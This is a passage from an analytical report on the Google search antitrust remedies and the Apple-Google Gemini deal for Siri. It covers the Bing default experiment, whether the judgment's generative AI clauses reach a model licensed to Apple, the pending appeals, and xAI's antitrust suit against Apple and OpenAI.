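For some of the $10 group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page without their knowledge. These participants' rating of the relevance of Bing's links hardly improved. Allcott and colleagues infer that Google users had expected Bing's ordinary results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

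The Default Change group shows the effect of inattention. Nobody asked these people to choose again after the two days, and about 40% of their searches stayed on Bing, compared with 22% in the Switch Bonus group. The gap is partly because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one. But among those still on Bing who answered the exit survey, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep using it.

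The researchers combined these effects in a model of demand. For people whose browser starts with Google, Bing's share is

$$s_B = (1-\varphi)\,S\big(\Delta\tilde{\zeta} - \sigma(1-\delta)\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the fraction of people who never reconsider their default, $\Delta\tilde{\zeta}$ is how much better people think Bing is than Google (a negative number for most), and $\sigma(1-\delta)$ is the nuisance of switching, spread over the time they expect to use the new search engine. The function $S$ gives the fraction of attentive people who would choose Bing at that level of perceived quality, allowing for differences in taste.

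They estimate $\varphi$ at 34% and the nuisance of switching at effectively zero, less than half a cent per two weeks. The median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it. That 21-cent difference is small, but many people are nearly indifferent between the two search engines, so a slightly better opinion of Bing leads many of them to switch.

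The researchers used the model to estimate the effects of other arrangements. If everyone paid attention, could switch freely and knew how good both search engines were, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. A screen asking new Chrome users to choose a search engine would add only 1.3 percentage points, because most people would choose Google without having tried Bing. Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points, but would leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, since many people who strongly prefer Google would never get around to changing it back.

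These results may not fully apply to the iPhone. The researchers could not run parts of the experiment on phones, where switching may be harder. Their participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. Three of the five researchers had also worked at Microsoft Research, a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google, and Microsoft's Bing supplied data.

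### How much of it was quality

Google argued that its partners chose its search engine because it was the best. The court agreed with much of this, calling Google's product "the industry's highest quality search engine", crediting the company's engineers and business decisions, and noting that Microsoft had been slow to adapt to phones. In the remedies phase, Google added that nobody had produced evidence that any browser maker, phone maker or carrier wanted a different default. Mehta answered that this critique "goes too far", because the contracts had contributed significantly to maintaining the monopoly, even if they were not the only cause.

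The experiment fits that middle position fairly well. Even without the obstacles in the model, Google would keep about three quarters of a market it shares only with Bing, but Bing's share would more than double. In a summary in ProMarket, the researchers say that Google does offer higher quality but that consumers overestimate its lead.

Their evidence gives less support to the third link in the court's loop, the role of data. Using Bing's search records, Allcott and colleagues estimated how quickly results for a new query improve as more people search for it. They calculated that if Bing had all of Google's data, people would click its top result on 24.8% of searches instead of 23.5%. An improvement that small would hardly change market shares, especially as the sabotaged rankings had no statistically clear effect on whether people stayed with Bing. The researchers call this analysis more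 speculative than the rest. It measures only the gain from search-and-click records, whereas the court considered everything Google does with user data, including its ads.

If they are right, the default protected Google mainly by keeping people from trying a rival and by bringing in the advertising money that paid for the next contract, and data helped less than the court believed. The lack of user data in the Gemini deal would then be only one of several differences from the search deal, and perhaps not the most important.

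### What changes when Apple is the one paying

Three days after Apple and Google announced the Gemini deal, Kshirsagar (2026) compared it with their search deal in *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus*. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator who runs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls Google's search payment to Apple a "non-compete payment" because it rewards Apple for staying out of search. He calls Apple's reported $1 billion payment for Gemini a "service fee".

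Apple's incentives support this distinction. If Apple replaced Google search with its own engine, it would lose the $20 billion and have to earn it back from advertisers. If it dropped Gemini, it would save the $1 billion but have to pay for a replacement. Both moves would be expensive, but Google's payments discourage only the first. A rival can also beat Google's offer for Siri by charging less or supplying a better model. Microsoft could not beat Google's offer in search even by giving Apple all its search revenue.

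Kshirsagar's reading of the price is more open to question. He suggests that a fee as low as $1 billion may mean foundation models are becoming a commodity, which several suppliers can provide equally well, and he cites a Bloomberg report that Google won partly on price. But Google had already paid to develop Gemini, so almost any fee above the extra cost of serving Apple was worth accepting. Competition between two or three suppliers could push the price close to that cost even if nobody else could make a comparable model. A supplier might also start low if it hoped to raise the price once Apple depended on it.

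He does not find the low price reassuring. His alternative explanation is that Apple could not keep up, and he thinks both explanations could be true, with a few companies controlling a product that is much the same whoever makes it. He counts three candidates for the contract, all backed by a giant cloud company: Google, OpenAI (Microsoft) and Anthropic (Amazon). He asks what chance a startup has if Apple, with its money and its customers, could not build a competitive model alone. This is a serious worry about the number of suppliers, but it would be just as serious if Apple had signed with OpenAI, so it doesn't show that the deal gives Google power over the others.

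Kshirsagar proposes judging the deal by what Apple does next. If Apple speeds up its own work on advanced models, the deal was a bridge, and if its team shrinks and its schedules slip, the deal was a "white flag". Apple says it greatly increased its own training for its June models, which suggests a bridge, though the company was unlikely to describe the deal as a surrender.

### Whether the Gemini deal has a loop of its own

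Each person who kept Google as their default search engine helped Google improve its search results slightly and bid slightly more for the next default deal. The Gemini deal would work the same way only if Siri's popularity improved Gemini or earned Google more money, and Google used that advantage to keep its place in Siri.

Apple's published terms prevent Google from reading Siri requests or training on them, so the Gemini deal lacks the data link. Google could still learn something from working with Apple. If Apple's engineers report that a model struggles with long tasks or with Korean, Google can fix the problem in Gemini for all its customers. But any large customer gives its supplier this kind of feedback, and the feedback doesn't grow with each request the way search data does. Google can learn much more from users who talk to the Gemini app directly.

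Apple's fee gives Google a weak financial advantage. Google can spend the money on better models, which could help it win the next contract. In search, though, Google's revenue grew with use because each query was a chance to sell an ad. Siri shows no ads for Google to sell, and neither company has said whether Apple's fee rises with use. If the fee is flat, Google earns nothing extra when Siri becomes more popular. Even if the true total is several times the reported $1 billion, it is much less than the $26.3 billion Google paid for search defaults in a single year.

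Rivals do lose something, because people who get good answers from Siri have less reason to open ChatGPT or Grok, and some may never find out whether they would have preferred one of them. Allcott and colleagues found that this kind of inexperience protected Google from Bing. But here it protects Siri, and it would do so equally if Apple had trained the model alone or bought it from Anthropic, because the protection comes from Apple's control of the phone.

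Google can therefore gain only so much from a default that doesn't carry its name. In the experiment, people who tried Bing knew they were using Bing, and many changed their minds about it and stayed. But if Apple replaced Gemini with another model of similar quality, iPhone owners would probably not notice, and they would have no habit or loyalty to draw them back to Google. Inattention, which keeps a third of people on whatever search engine they start with, would favor the replacement.

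Apple has made this kind of change before. Siri took its web results from Bing from 2013 until 2017, when Apple switched to Google. Users didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft had no way to appeal to them. Being a hidden supplier has one advantage. Google reached all of Siri's users by persuading only Apple, though Apple can also take them all away by switching again.

The older search deal may still affect AI more than the Gemini deal does. According to Mehta, Cue testified at the remedies hearing that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead. When Siri answers a question someone would otherwise have typed into Safari, Apple risks losing a little of the advertising revenue Google shares with it, whichever company supplied Siri's model. The search payments therefore give Apple a reason to keep Siri from replacing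 too much web search, much as they gave it a reason not to build a search engine. No published evidence shows that Apple has held Siri back for this reason, but the incentive is closer to what the court condemned than anything known about the Gemini contract.

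## Whether the search judgment restricts the Gemini deal

The search judgment includes rules for Google's AI contracts, and one of those rules names Siri. The rules clearly apply if Google pays Apple to put the Gemini app on the iPhone. It is much less clear whether they apply when Apple pays Google for a model that Siri runs on, and pending appeals could change or cancel the rules before any court has to decide that question.

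### Why a search case covers AI

No witness at the 2023 liability trial testified that generative AI (GenAI) was a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in spring 2025 described it as one. Judge Amit Mehta recounted this change in his remedies opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September. He wrote that one aim of the remedies was now to ensure that "Google's dominance in search does not carry over into the GenAI space".

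Google objected that AI products were outside the markets it had monopolized. Mehta replied that chatbots and search engines both meet a wide range of information needs, so a chatbot can take business from a search engine even though each does things the other can't. He also had a precedent from the Microsoft litigation two decades earlier. The court in that case had extended its remedies to server software that played no part in the original violation, because that software could threaten Microsoft's monopoly in a similar way. Google conceded that the court could restrict how it distributes the Gemini app and Google Assistant, its older voice assistant.

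Competition in AI also gave Mehta a reason for restraint. He found the AI business highly competitive, with new entrants, plenty of capital and no lasting leader in quality. OpenAI put its own share of the American market at about 85% in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that might challenge search, which gave him "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors" if better products appeared.

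Google's AI rivals can be strong enough to make a breakup unnecessary and still need protection from exclusive contracts. But the case for restraint relies on a forecast that several groups have told the appeals court is wrong.

### What Mehta ordered and what he refused

The remedies last six years from 3 February 2026. Besides restricting Google's contracts, they require Google to do the following:

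- give qualified competitors some data from its search index and from users' searches, at marginal cost
- supply those competitors with search results and search ads for five years, while they build up their own
- disclose important changes to its ad auctions
- pay for a committee of five technical experts who help the government enforce the judgment.

Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He wrote that Google had not used its ownership of the browser to impose the illegal contracts, and that lawful conduct had also been important to Google's dominance. More than 80% of Chrome's monthly users are outside the United States, and the browser depends heavily on Google's infrastructure. The government's economist expected a sale to move only about 7% of the market to rivals. Mehta also rejected a proposal to make Google sell Android if competition had not improved after five years. Google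 therefore kept both products that Musk later cited.

The government also wanted to stop Google from paying for search defaults. Mehta thought the reasons for a ban were sound but declined to order one "at this time". He expected many partners to keep Google as their default even without payment, which would save Google tens of billions of dollars on Apple alone. Others might accept less money from a worse search engine. Mozilla feared that losing the payments could put Firefox out of business, and phone makers warned of higher prices. Mehta said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

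He also turned down several smaller requests, including screens asking users to choose a search engine, a requirement to report AI investments, and general bans on retaliation and on getting around the judgment.

### Which AI products the judgment covers

The remedies opinion explained what Mehta intended, but Google has to obey the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) of 5 December. Its AI rules depend on three definitions:

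- A **GenAI Product** is any software, service, feature or other product that uses generative AI and has, as one of its main jobs, answering questions on many different subjects from a broad range of public information.
- A **Google GenAI Product** is a GenAI Product "offered by Google". The definition names the Gemini app as an example.
- A **Third-Party GenAI Product** is a GenAI Product that Google does not own.

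ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are all Third-Party GenAI Products. Siri AI probably is too, since it answers general questions and belongs to Apple. An AI tool that only retouches photos isn't a GenAI Product.

Mehta explained his wording in a second opinion, the *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that accompanied the judgment. The government had proposed covering anything that uses generative AI, including features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google had proposed narrower terms, which Mehta thought might exclude everything except consumer mobile apps. He adopted the government's definition and added Google's requirement about answering questions.

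Google also cannot avoid the judgment by signing through a sister company. Mehta defined "Google" to include Alphabet subsidiaries, such as its AI laboratory DeepMind, when they control or oversee the products concerned.

### Which agreements it forbids

The contract rules are in Section III of the judgment. Most of them apply to the Google Search app, Chrome, Google Assistant and any Google GenAI Product.

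| Clause | What Google may not do | Whether it applies to Apple |
|---|---|---|
| III.A–D | License the Play Store or another Google app only if the partner also carries or uses one of the four products | No, according to Mehta, because Apple does not contract for Google's apps as Android phone makers do |
| III.E–G | Make anything of value, or an app license, depend on a phone maker or carrier avoiding a rival search service, browser or GenAI Product | Apparently yes, because Apple makes phones |
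| III.H–J | Make payment for placing one of the four products depend on another placement | No, for the same reason as III.A–D |
| III.K | Keep an agreement for more than one year if it requires, or makes anything of value depend on, the distribution, use or licensing of one of the four products | Yes |
| III.L | Make payment for one browser default depend on another, for Google Search or a Google GenAI Product | Yes, as the developer of Safari |
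| III.M | Do the same with defaults in Apple's own features, including Safari, Siri and Spotlight | Yes, by name |

Any default agreement that clauses III.L and III.M permit can also last no more than one year and must let the partner promote rival search services and AI products. All these rules concern the United States, and those about devices cover only devices sold there.

The judgment's term for anything of value is "Consideration". It includes money, technical support and "preferential licensing terms", so a discount counts.

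Google wanted to sign longer contracts that partners could leave each year without a penalty. Mehta insisted that the contracts end. Google's partners had tended to renew without seriously considering anyone else, and a fixed end date lets rivals know when to prepare a bid. He also wrote most of the clauses as "Google shall not condition" instead of banning only agreements that contain a condition, so they cover unwritten threats as well as written terms.

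An exclusive contract violates the judgment only if it breaks one of the judgment's specific clauses. The government asked for a clause banning all exclusive contracts for the distribution of Google's search and AI products, but Mehta rejected it as "far too broad and vague". The summary in the remedies opinion had announced a general bar on exclusive distribution contracts, which makes the judgment sound stricter than it is.

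Apple and Google announced the Gemini deal three weeks before the judgment took effect. That timing does not exempt the deal from the one-year limit, because III.K forbids Google to "enter or maintain" an agreement that breaks the limit.

The actual contract is secret, but applying these clauses to three invented terms shows which kinds of deal they would stop.

### An unbranded model, licensed for four years

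It is unclear whether the judgment restricts a deal in which Google licenses a Gemini model to Apple for four years, Apple pays $1 billion a year, and users see only the name Siri. Of the hypothetical deals considered here, this one is closest to what is publicly known about the actual deal.

The one-year limit applies only if the model is a Google GenAI Product. There are good textual arguments that it is. The definition includes "software" and "service", a Gemini model can answer questions on almost any topic, and Mehta deliberately avoided limiting the definition to consumer apps. But the definition also describes a product as something that "makes use of" AI models, which suggests that the product is what a company builds with a model, not the model itself. The product that answers iPhone owners' questions is Siri, which Apple offers. This second reading seems somewhat stronger, particularly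 if Apple runs its own models, trained with Gemini's help, rather than Gemini itself.

The one-year limit mentions "use" and "license" as well as distribution, so it matters less whether supplying a model counts as *distributing* a product. The remedies opinion gives the government some support on that question. In a paragraph about rival AI products "obtaining distribution", Mehta listed Microsoft's licensing of OpenAI's models for Bing and DuckDuckGo's use of other companies' models in its chat service. He seems to have thought of supplying a model as a way of reaching users. But he wasn't defining a legal term there, and he later stressed that Google's obligations come from the judgment, not from his opinions.

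Even if the model is a Google GenAI Product, the judgment restricts the deal only if the contract requires Apple to use or distribute the model, or makes something of value depend on Apple doing so. A plain license lets Apple use the model without obliging it to. Apple's fee is something of value and depends on the license, but reading the clause that literally would limit any American company's paid Gemini subscription to one year. Mehta's reasoning was about Google's deals with companies that distribute its products, and he gave no sign of wanting to restrict ordinary sales. A minimum volume or a promise to keep Siri on Gemini would be riskier for Google because it would require Apple to use the model.

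The rule about Siri has a similar gap. It covers payments for making a Google product the "default GenAI Product" in an Apple feature, but the judgment never defines that phrase. It defines a default search engine as the one that responds if the user doesn't choose another. By analogy, the default in Siri could be the model that answers if the user doesn't choose one. But it could also be the assistant the user sees, which is Apple's.

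Neither Google nor its rivals would benefit in every respect from a ruling that models are not products. The ban on paying Apple to avoid rivals also protects only GenAI Products, so if Anthropic's models are not GenAI Products, the ban might not stop Google from paying to be the only outside supplier of Siri's models. The government could reply that a version of Siri built on Claude would itself be a Third-Party GenAI Product, and that Google cannot pay a phone maker to refrain from developing one. That argument seems reasonable, but no court has ruled on it.

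### A payment to make the Gemini app a default

Suppose instead that Google offers Apple $5 for every American iPhone on which the side button opens the Gemini app. The definition names the Gemini app, so the judgment plainly applies, but it does not forbid the payment.

The agreement would have to end within a year and let Apple promote rival chatbots. If Google paid Apple $5 for each phone that used Gemini, Apple could choose Gemini for half its phones and Claude for the rest, and still collect $5 for each Gemini phone. Google could not raise the rate to $8 on the condition that Apple choose Gemini for every phone. It also could not reduce its payments for search in Safari if Apple assigned the side button to Claude.

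These rules make it easier for rivals to bid for each default, but they don't limit how much Google can bid. Google could win the side button every year by outbidding everyone else.

### A discount for offering no rival chatbot

Suppose Google charges Apple $1 billion a year for its model, but only $800 million if Apple drops ChatGPT from Siri and offers no other rival chatbot. This would violate III.G because the discount is a preferential licensing term, ChatGPT is a Third-Party GenAI Product, and Apple would get the lower price for refusing to distribute it. This holds whether or not Google's model counts as a product, because the clause concerns what Apple has to give up.

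A volume discount is harder to judge. Google could charge less per request as Apple sends it more requests, without mentioning rivals. Apple would then lose part of the discount with each request it sent to Claude instead, and a steep enough discount could keep it from using Claude at all. The clause forbids making a benefit depend on avoiding a rival, and a court might not find that a volume discount does this. The government had wanted a general ban on exclusive contracts partly to catch new forms of exclusivity like this one. It could still challenge the discount under the Sherman Act, but it would have to prove harm to competition.

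### Who can enforce the rules

Musk's company cannot sue Google for violating the judgment. Outsiders can only complain to Google's compliance officer, the technical committee, or the federal and state governments that brought the case. The technical committee can inspect Google's documents and interview its staff, so it could read the Gemini contract. But it must keep what it learns confidential, and its members may not speak publicly about their work.

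Musk's company also counts as a "Competitor" because it makes a chatbot. If it showed a plan to compete in or with search and met the security requirements, it could apply for Google's search data and use it to improve Grok. In May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that Google had not yet had to provide any data because the license terms, privacy safeguards and eligibility criteria were unfinished. In the autumn, Google and the government were still arguing about how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported Google's complaint that the government was asking for more than Mehta had ordered.

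### Whether a non-exclusive deal can still do harm

Madhavi Singh of Yale's Thurman Arnold Project argued in the Bloomberg Law article *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech's Antitrust Catch-22* (2026) that the Gemini deal might satisfy the search judgment and still weaken competition. iPhone owners were always free to change their search engine, she wrote, but almost none did. She concluded that "defaults matter more than formal exclusivity". Users may find it even harder to change Siri's underlying model than their search engine, and access to Gemini may also discourage Apple from building a competing model.

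Singh is right that a formal freedom to switch can mean little in practice. But the search contracts didn't rely only on inertia; they also barred Apple from presetting another search engine in Safari. If iPhone owners cannot change Siri's model, they are bound by Apple's choice, but Apple may be able to choose another company's model next year. Her comparison works best if the contract or the cost of switching also ties Apple to Google.

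Singh's concern about timing is harder to answer. Section 2 of the Sherman Act requires proof of harm to competition, and she accepts that several strong companies now compete in AI models. She argues that by the time a plaintiff could prove harm, one company might have a lead that no court could undo. The search judgment partly avoids this problem, because the government can enforce its AI clauses without first proving that Google has monopolized AI. But if those clauses do not cover a model supplied to Apple, the government cannot use them against the Gemini deal.

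Before Apple and Google announced the deal, Max Kershen, a law student, wrote an analysis for Vanderbilt Law School of whether exclusive agreements to integrate Gemini into iPhones would conflict with the antitrust rulings. Relying on the September decision and press reports, he thought a court would probably not find that the deal violated the remedies decision. His prediction fits the more natural reading of the later judgment, but he did not discuss the one-year limit or the clause that names Siri. He also cited two law professors, Erik Hovenkamp and Douglas Melamed, who considered the restrictions on exclusive dealing too narrow.

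The deal can be defended as lawful competition because Apple needed a better model and several companies could supply one. Antitrust law is supposed to protect that kind of choice. Singh says defenders compare the model to a camera lens, since Apple picks the supplier and nobody expects users to have a say. Rivals lose one very large customer but can still sell models to other phone makers and offer their own apps on the iPhone. Even if the contract is exclusive, courts usually presume that a term of a year or less is reasonable.

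This is a strong argument if the contract leaves Apple free to use other suppliers and contains no loyalty discount. Singh answers that a foundation model, unlike a lens, may come to influence what millions of people read, write and buy. That makes a dominant supplier of models more worrying, but it doesn't show that this contract would create one.

Ramzanali and Thayer raise a different objection in ProMarket, arguing that Google built its lead in AI with cash, computing power and data from its illegal search monopoly. If so, Google may have won Apple's business partly because of its past violations, even if the contract itself is harmless. But the same would be true of every Gemini sale, so their argument is a better reason to strengthen the search remedies than to single out the Apple deal.

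### The appeals

Google appealed on 16 January 2026, four days after announcing the Gemini deal. Berg (2026) reported in *DOJ, AGs Lodge Cross-Appeal Over Google Search Remedies* that the Justice Department and the states filed their own appeal on 3 February. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, is considering the appeals together.

Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole case. In its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026), filed on 22 May, Google challenges both the finding of liability and the remedies, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. Google repeated its argument that it had won on merit in a brief filed in October. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes that brief: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws."

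The Justice Department and the states defend the verdict but want tougher remedies. In a brief of 28 July, they argued that Mehta made "one legal error" by refusing to ban payments without determining whether a ban was needed, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). In October the states warned that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

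Outside groups have taken both sides. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) supports Google. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) asks the court to send the case back with instructions to prohibit payments for defaults. Apple, which has billions of dollars a year at stake, told the court it intended to file a brief.

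The advocacy group Economic Liberties disputes Mehta's reliance on competition from AI, arguing in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* that Google's search monopoly controls AI competition, not the other way round. It points out that Anthropic has committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips, and that Google's share of search shows no sign of shrinking since the contract rules took effect. The search figures cover only about six months, which is too short a time to judge a six-year remedy, especially with the data sharing delayed. Anthropic's reliance on Google is better evidence for the group's case, because a company that depends on Google for computing power may be less able to challenge it.

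In October, the Justice Department and Google asked for priority so that the court could hear oral argument as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The argument was still unscheduled on 21 October, according to the cover of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal*, filed that day. Even if the judges hear the case in December, they may not rule until well into 2027.

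### What each outcome would change

If Google wins completely, the entire judgment disappears, including its AI rules. Google could then sign a five-year contract to make the Gemini app Siri's default, or offer Apple a discount for dropping ChatGPT. Anyone who objected would have to bring a new case under the ordinary antitrust laws and prove harm in a market that Mehta has described as highly competitive. The current Gemini contract might not change, but Google would face fewer restrictions when renewing it.

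The court could also uphold the verdict but cut back the remedies. In its brief, Google challenges the duties to share data and supply search results, and argues that a ban on certain contract terms is enough. A ruling along those lines would probably keep the rules that matter most for the Gemini deal, but companies such as Musk's would lose a chance to use Google's search data.

If the appeals court leaves the judgment unchanged, its rules will last until February 2032. It would still be unclear whether a model counts as a product under those rules, and the answer would most likely come after the government accused Google of a violation or asked Mehta for a clarification.

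If the government won on payments, the question would probably go back to Mehta, who could again decide against banning them. If he did ban them, Apple would lose most of its reason to protect Google's search business from Siri, though Google might keep many of its defaults for free. The effect on AI would depend on the ban's wording. If it covered AI products, Google could not pay Apple to have the iPhone's side button open the Gemini app, but Apple could still pay Google for the model behind Siri.

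## Musk's stake and his companies' suit against Apple and OpenAI

When Musk objected to the Gemini deal, his company xAI made a rival to Gemini and was already suing Apple over access to Siri. He had also been warning about Google's power over AI for more than a decade. His business interest and his earlier warnings both affect how credible his objection is. The lawsuit puts an earlier version of that objection before a court.

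### What Musk stood to lose

Grok competes with Gemini for users, business customers and places in other companies' products. xAI wanted Grok in Siri, and its lawsuit claims that it "sought an integration" with Apple Intelligence and that Apple refused, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration*. Five months after xAI sued, Apple gave Google a larger role than the one it had denied Grok. A better Siri would also give iPhone owners less reason to open the Grok app, whoever supplied the model.

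Musk had his own channels for distributing AI. Scarcella's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* reported that xAI bought X in March 2025 for $33 billion, partly to help train its chatbot, and that Tesla offers Grok in its cars. In February 2026, a few weeks after Musk's post, SpaceX acquired xAI, including X. Musk now controlled a foundation model, a social network, a satellite internet service and a car company. This resembles the combination he objected to at Google, on a much smaller scale. X has hundreds of millions of users while Android runs on billions of devices, and neither X nor Tesla controls which assistant a phone opens. Google had owned shares in SpaceX since 2015, so the merger gave it a small indirect interest in Grok.

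Grok still depended on Apple to reach iPhone owners. In January 2026, the month of Musk's post, Apple privately warned xAI that it would remove Grok from the App Store unless the company stopped the chatbot from making sexualized deepfakes. MacRumors reported the warning, citing a letter from Apple to US senators that NBC News obtained. Apple may have had good reason for the warning, but it shows that Apple can cut Grok off from the iPhone, which Google cannot do.

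### Earlier quarrels with Apple

Musk's disputes with Apple began before xAI existed. In November 2022, shortly after he bought Twitter, he claimed that Apple had threatened to remove it from the App Store and said he would make his own phone if he had no other choice. Within days he met Tim Cook and called the matter a misunderstanding.

On 10 June 2024, Apple announced that Siri would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT. Musk wrote the same day that if Apple built OpenAI's technology into its operating system, "then Apple devices will be banned at my companies". OpenAI (2026) quoted the post in a court brief to show that he had focused on the partnership from its first day. He objected then on security grounds. By August 2025 he was accusing Apple of an "unequivocal antitrust violation" and promising immediate legal action, because he believed Apple favored ChatGPT in its App Store rankings.

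Musk's position on security is hard to reconcile with his company's wish to have Grok built into the operating system. If building in an outside chatbot is dangerous enough to ban iPhones from his offices, it isn't obvious that choosing Grok would remove the danger. He could answer that he trusts his own company and distrusts OpenAI, but then he would be objecting to the supplier rather than to the integration itself.

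### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

Musk's warnings about Google go back further and are better documented. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then the best-known laboratory working toward human-level AI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that if nobody could stop the development of AI, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk thought the idea was worth discussing. By the end of the year, they and several others had founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

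Emails made public in Musk's litigation with OpenAI show that the concern lasted. In February 2016 he told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In early 2018 he wrote that OpenAI could "even hope to hold a candle to Google" only by joining Tesla, and that even then its chance of becoming a counterweight was small. He left OpenAI's board that year. In his 2024 complaint against OpenAI, he said the laboratory's original purpose was to be a "vital counterbalance" to Google and DeepMind.

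Musk was suspicious of Google before he founded xAI in 2023, so he did not invent that suspicion in January 2026 to suit the company. His record of opposing concentrated power in general is weaker. OpenAI says that in 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Musk asked for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, objected in an email that September that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control" over a future human-level AI. Sutskever pointed out that Musk feared such a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The plan for OpenAI to join Tesla would also have countered Google's power by giving more to Musk.

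In February 2025, Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The bid came up again at his trial against the company in April 2026. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that Musk's lawyers had failed to object to a document, which opened the way to potentially damaging evidence about the offer. Six months after the bid, Musk's companies told another court that ChatGPT had 80% of the chatbot market. If OpenAI had accepted the offer, Musk, who owns Grok, would have led the group that controlled ChatGPT.

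The trial concerned a different concentration of power. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit's mission by taking billions of dollars from Microsoft and turning the organization into a business. Before the trial opened, Bloomberg Law's *Musk and Altman Head to Trial in Feud Over Future of OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI accused him of harassing a competitor. Musk testified for three days. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) described testimony that cast some doubt on his version of events.

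Musk lost his case against OpenAI in May. A nine-member advisory jury unanimously rejected all his claims in less than two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict at once, according to LawFuel's *The OpenAI Defense*. The jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and it has even less bearing on whether Google has too much power.

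Bloomberg Law's *Musk–OpenAI Fight Signals AI Antitrust Battle* (2026) summarizes law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy's argument that Musk's complaint left out the larger question behind the trial, which is whether leading AI companies will stay independent or come to rely on technology giants for money, computing and support. On this view, Musk identified a real problem in 2015, but OpenAI, which he helped create as an alternative to Google, came to depend on Microsoft within a few years.

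### The complaint of August 2025

X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, on 25 August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had threatened to sue two weeks before the 61-page complaint was filed. The complaint alleges that Apple and OpenAI are monopolists who joined forces. According to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*, it alleges that Apple has 65% of the US smartphone market and OpenAI has 80% of the generative AI chatbot market.

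The companies brought claims under both sections of the Sherman Act and under Texas law. They asked for an order ending the alleged conduct and for treble damages, meaning three times the harm they could prove, which they put in the billions of dollars. Their theory of how ChatGPT's place in Siri hurt Grok has several steps:

1. Apple makes ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone. Owners who want a different one have to install an app, which cannot work with Siri in the same way.
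2. Siri's users send their questions to ChatGPT, and OpenAI gains prompts that no rival can obtain.
3. OpenAI uses the extra prompts and users to improve ChatGPT, while Grok and others improve more slowly.
4. Apple adds to the advantage in its App Store by putting ChatGPT on its "Must-Have Apps" list, ranking competitors lower and delaying approval of Grok's updates.
5. Weak chatbots also protect the iPhone. A strong "super app", which combines chat, payments and other services and works on any phone, would make people less dependent on Apple's devices.

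The first three steps follow the loop the court found in the search case, with prompts in place of search queries. They also rely on the assumption behind Musk's January post, that an AI company gains lasting power from a place in Siri.

The second and third steps have a weakness. When Apple announced the feature, it said that OpenAI would not store requests from people who used ChatGPT without an account, and that OpenAI's ordinary data policies would apply only to people who connected one. If OpenAI kept to those terms, it could learn only from people who connected an account, many of whom were presumably ChatGPT users already.

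The 65% figure also says little about how much of the market the agreement closed to Grok. iPhone owners could install Grok whenever they liked, so the agreement closed only the questions that went through Siri. Suppose that phone owners all use chatbots equally often, and ignore computers. The closed share is then roughly

$$F = p \times c \times u$$

where $p$ is the iPhone's share of phones, $c$ is the fraction of iPhones able to run the ChatGPT feature, and $u$ is the fraction of chatbot questions that their owners ask through Siri. With the complaint's 65% for $p$, and invented values of 40% for $c$ and 20% for $u$, the result is

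$$F = 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.20 = 5.2\%$$

That is far below the 40% or 50% that courts usually look for under Section 1. Musk's companies would need a much higher $u$, or evidence that people who try ChatGPT in Siri stop considering other chatbots elsewhere. The experiment on Bing and Google suggests that this can happen, since inexperience with Bing kept many people on Google. But ChatGPT was already by far the best-known chatbot, so Siri can explain only a small part of its lead.

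The plaintiffs must also prove antitrust injury. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a company can recover only for harm that comes from a loss of competition. If iPhone owners used Grok less because they preferred ChatGPT, xAI lost money without suffering an antitrust injury. JURIST considered this requirement a significant hurdle.

### Apple's defense

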